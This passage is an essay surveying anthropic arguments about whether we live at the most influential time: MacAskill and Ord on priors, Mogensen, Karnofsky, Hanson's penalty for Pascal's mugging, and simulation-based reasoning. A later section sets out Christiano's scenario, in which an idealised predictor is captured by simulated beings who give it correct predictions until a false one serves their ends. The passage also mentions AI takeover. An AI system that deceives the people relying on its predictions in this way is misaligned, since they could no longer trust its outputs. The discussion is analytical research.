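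MacAskill's (2020) argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* starts from SSA. He supposes that there will be a trillion trillion people, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. He also accepts SIA, but thinks it makes no difference here because the question is where we are within one vast future, not how large the future is.

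MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most important time ever "fishy". If someone deals a supposedly shuffled pack in perfect order, we should conclude that they never shuffled it. Similarly, if we seem to live at the most important time ever, we should suspect a mistake in our reasoning. We notice current events more easily than those in the distant past or future, and many people in the past would have had good reason to think that they lived at the decisive moment. MacAskill guesses that one century in a hundred would look decisive without being so, which means that looking decisive provides a Bayes factor of at most 100.

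In the comments on the 2019 post, Ord accepted much of this but rejected the prior. He preferred one that declines over time, because some events, such as extinction or one group's values becoming permanent, can't happen later if they have already happened. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. If one counts people instead of years, the next century is about a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20.

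The choice of prior matters far more than the evidence:

| Prior | Chance that this is the decisive century | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a million centuries equally likely | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| MacAskill, only the first tenth of them | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | 84% |

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives silly results for other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person who will ever live, even if billions were sure to follow. If only three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to three quarters, even though one of them must be. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

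Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a later person from being stronger. He also thought MacAskill's prior proves too much, because it makes extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at evidence about weapons or diseases. This reminded him of the presumptuous philosopher. Another commenter pointed out that a similar prior would have almost ruled out a trip to the Moon in humanity's first million years.

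Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a mistake in how one might apply SSA. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average value of 1/*N*. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average value of *N*. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people alive at the time of writing are the last. That possibility alone contributes

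0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. MacAskill can say that he asked about something else, namely being influential *and* having a vast future. But as Mogensen notes, anyone who knew that humanity had a vast future ahead would have no reason to worry about extinction. A generation that dies in a disaster it could have prevented had enormous influence, even though the future turned out to be small. MacAskill's definition leaves that generation out, so the low prior is not a good reason to neglect the risk.

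The low prior also doesn't account for our knowledge that we are early. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that the million most influential people are among the first 100 billion. A random person from those 100 billion would then have a one in a million chance of being one of them. That is a trillion times larger than the prior MacAskill starts from, even before considering how few people have tried to influence the long-term future. MacAskill treats our early position as evidence that should raise the probability somewhat. How much it should depends on how likely early people are to have unusual influence, which has to be judged from history and technology because SSA doesn't determine it.

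He also argued that people's influence over the future has been rising because their knowledge has. A well-meaning European in 1600 knew nothing of AI or the likely length of the future, and would have done better to pass resources on to us. Perhaps we should do the same for our descendants. Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support this argument. If recruiting altruists counts as investing, it is hard to see why permanently changing a society's values should count as spending.

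### Is every view of the future wild?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky says he thinks AI could lead to an explosion of productivity this century, after which our descendants might spread through the galaxy and stay there for billions of years. He accepts that this view sounds like a delusion of grandeur. For years, the apparent absurdity of living at such a time was probably his main reason for doubting it.

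Karnofsky changed his mind because the alternatives seemed just as strange. On a more cautious view, all this might take another 100,000 years, but that is less than one pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history. He gives a combined probability of over 50 per cent to the various ways our descendants might never settle the galaxy, but thinks that being nearly certain they won't would require wild confidence about the limits of technology or the inevitability of extinction. The galaxy looks empty and we seem able to fill it, so our situation is odd on any view. Common Dreams (2021) notes that he relies on a 2018 paper from FHI for the conclusion that intelligent life is extremely rare.

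This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a vast future because it sounds absurd, but not to the doomsday argument. If the vast future would contain ten trillion times as many people as the future the sceptic expects, the doomsday argument favours the sceptic's view by ten trillion to one. Karnofsky could keep his original probabilities by accepting SIA.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't settle MacAskill's practical question either. If the decisive time is 100,000 years away, we are still among the earliest people in the history of the galaxy, but our best plan may be to save for later.

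In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that he was living at the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks we are entering one of the most critical periods ever. 80,000 Hours headed one part of its interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, and discusses dangers that include AI takeover and the permanent lock-in of values. In 2019 MacAskill had complained that the case for such views consisted of informal arguments and was not generally based on extrapolating trends. The 2025 paper extrapolates trends in AI capabilities and research effort. This kind of evidence can overcome a low prior because it makes bad reasoning a less likely explanation for why we seem to live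 at a special time.

### Hanson's penalty

In 2007, on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying, but whatever probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims so large that paying seems the better bet. Sandberg points out that this raises doubts about whether it is rational to investigate exotic existential risks.

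Hanson suggested a penalty on claims of this kind. If the fate of *N* people depends on one person's decision, only about one person in *N* can be in that position. The prior probability that you are the one should therefore be divided by *N*. If the story would otherwise have probability *p*, the expected number of people you save by paying is

(p/N) × N = p

The stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

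Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that the penalty is too strong. Even if the stranger tore open the sky to prove his powers, you would still have to disbelieve him, because no evidence a human brain can take in could overcome the penalty. The numbers in AI risk are less extreme. With a trillion trillion future people and a million others who share your influence, the penalty is one in a million trillion, the same as MacAskill's prior. Two independent pieces of evidence, each favoring the claim by a billion to one, would cancel it.

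The penalty comes from the same reasoning as SSA, and SIA cancels this penalty just as it cancels the doomsday shift. People who accept SIA therefore need another answer to the mugger, such as refusing to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what they do.

The doomsday argument reduces the expected size of the future in the same way. In Bostrom's example, ordinary evidence gives a 95 per cent chance that there will be 200 trillion people rather than 200 billion. The doomsday argument lowers that chance to 1.9 per cent, so the larger future contributes 3.7 trillion people to the expected total instead of 190 trillion. If the larger future had 200 quadrillion people, it would still contribute only about 3.8 trillion, so making the possible future larger no longer makes it more important to protect. But 3.7 trillion is still more than 400 times the number of people alive today, so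 even someone who accepts the doomsday argument has good reason to work on extinction risks they can reduce.

### If we are simulated, does AI risk matter less?

MacAskill's 2019 post gives another argument, which he says several people have thought of independently. Our descendants would probably simulate the most influential time in history more often than other times, so if we seem to live at that time, we are more likely to be in a simulation. Work on AI risk is worth much less inside a simulation, because the simulation probably won't last long, and if it ends, the simulators may run another. Seeming to live at a decisive time should therefore not make us much more confident that we really do.

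By itself, the possibility of being simulated makes little difference to whether the long-term future matters more than the present. Someone who is 20 per cent confident of being simulated should value the real long-term future at 80 per cent of what they otherwise would, and someone who is 99 per cent confident should value it at 1 per cent. If the future is a trillion times more important than the present, it is still far more important after either reduction.

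Brian Tomasik has made a stronger version of the argument, which takes into account what our simulated copies would do. Suppose the future will contain *F* lives, a fraction *f* of which will be lived in simulations of our time, and that *H* people really live in our time. Each of us then has about *fF*/*H* simulated copies, who all make the same choice as we do. If we help *k* people in the ordinary way, so does every copy. If we instead raise the chance that the future goes well by *d*, only the real version has any effect. Protecting the future is therefore better than ordinary help by a factor of

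dF / (k × fF/H) = dH / (kf)

The size of the future cancels out. Suppose 10 billion people are alive now, one life in a million is spent in a simulation of our time, and the choice is between helping ten people and improving the chances of the future by one in a trillion. The factor is then 1,000. If there were no simulations and the future held a trillion trillion lives, it would be 100 billion. Work on AI risk still comes out well ahead with simulations, but no longer by an astronomical margin, and it would come out behind if one life in a hundred were a simulation of our time and the improvement, *d*, were ten times smaller.

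The result depends on caring about what all one's copies achieve, as a total utilitarian does under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. It also depends on simulated people benefiting from ordinary help, which most of them wouldn't if the simulators made only a few of them conscious.

### Predictors that ask where they are

An AI that only makes predictions could also go wrong by reasoning about its location. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this might happen to an ideal predictor that uses Solomonoff induction. This method gives every computer program that would have produced the data so far a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It then predicts whatever the most heavily weighted programs produce next.

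To predict what a camera will record, a program can simulate our universe and then find the camera in it. Suppose the laws of physics take 300 bits to write down and the camera's location takes another 300. A different program might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and read its output from some easily specified place there. If the beings realize that someone may be using programs like theirs to make predictions, they can put a copy of the camera's data in that place. If this program is only 500 bits long, it gets 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the 600-bit program. The predictions would then be right until the beings saw a chance to gain something by making a false one.

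In effect, the predictor would assign a high probability to being in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it. The beings have to guess which of countless possible predictors to imitate, and each guess reduces their advantage. But they can focus on predictors whose users are about to make important decisions, while the honest program gains no advantage from the camera's importance.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Real AI systems choose among models small enough to train, none of which could simulate a universe in which such beings evolve. The worry is therefore mainly about treating Solomonoff induction as a model of perfect reasoning, and about how closely future systems might resemble it.

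### How much weight people give these arguments

Few people who discuss these arguments base their decisions on them. MacAskill was reluctant to conclude from our apparent importance that we live in a simulation, because he found it easier to believe that some of the arguments for our importance are weak. Bostrom says the cosmic host paper, which is still a draft, leaves out many relevant considerations.

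Readers discussing *Alignment by default* disagreed about whether to do more of this work. One warned against relying on reasoning that resembles Pascal's mugging, and against playing "4-dimensional chess as a mere mortal". Another thought that if a simple philosophical argument could reduce the expected chance of an AI catastrophe tenfold, people must be very confused about the topic, and more research might help. After his exchange with Ord, MacAskill also called for more research into how to choose prior probabilities.

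Some people have come to take simulations more seriously. In 2010, one LessWrong contributor suggested that we should think of ourselves as all our copies at once, but could still act mostly as if we were the real one, because its decisions might have the largest consequences. Fifteen years later, the same person considered the simulated copies about equally important, partly because there are many possible motives for running simulations, and partly because the real world seemed to be handling AI badly enough to make influence there less valuable. In practice, this mostly means writing for possible simulators as an extra audience.
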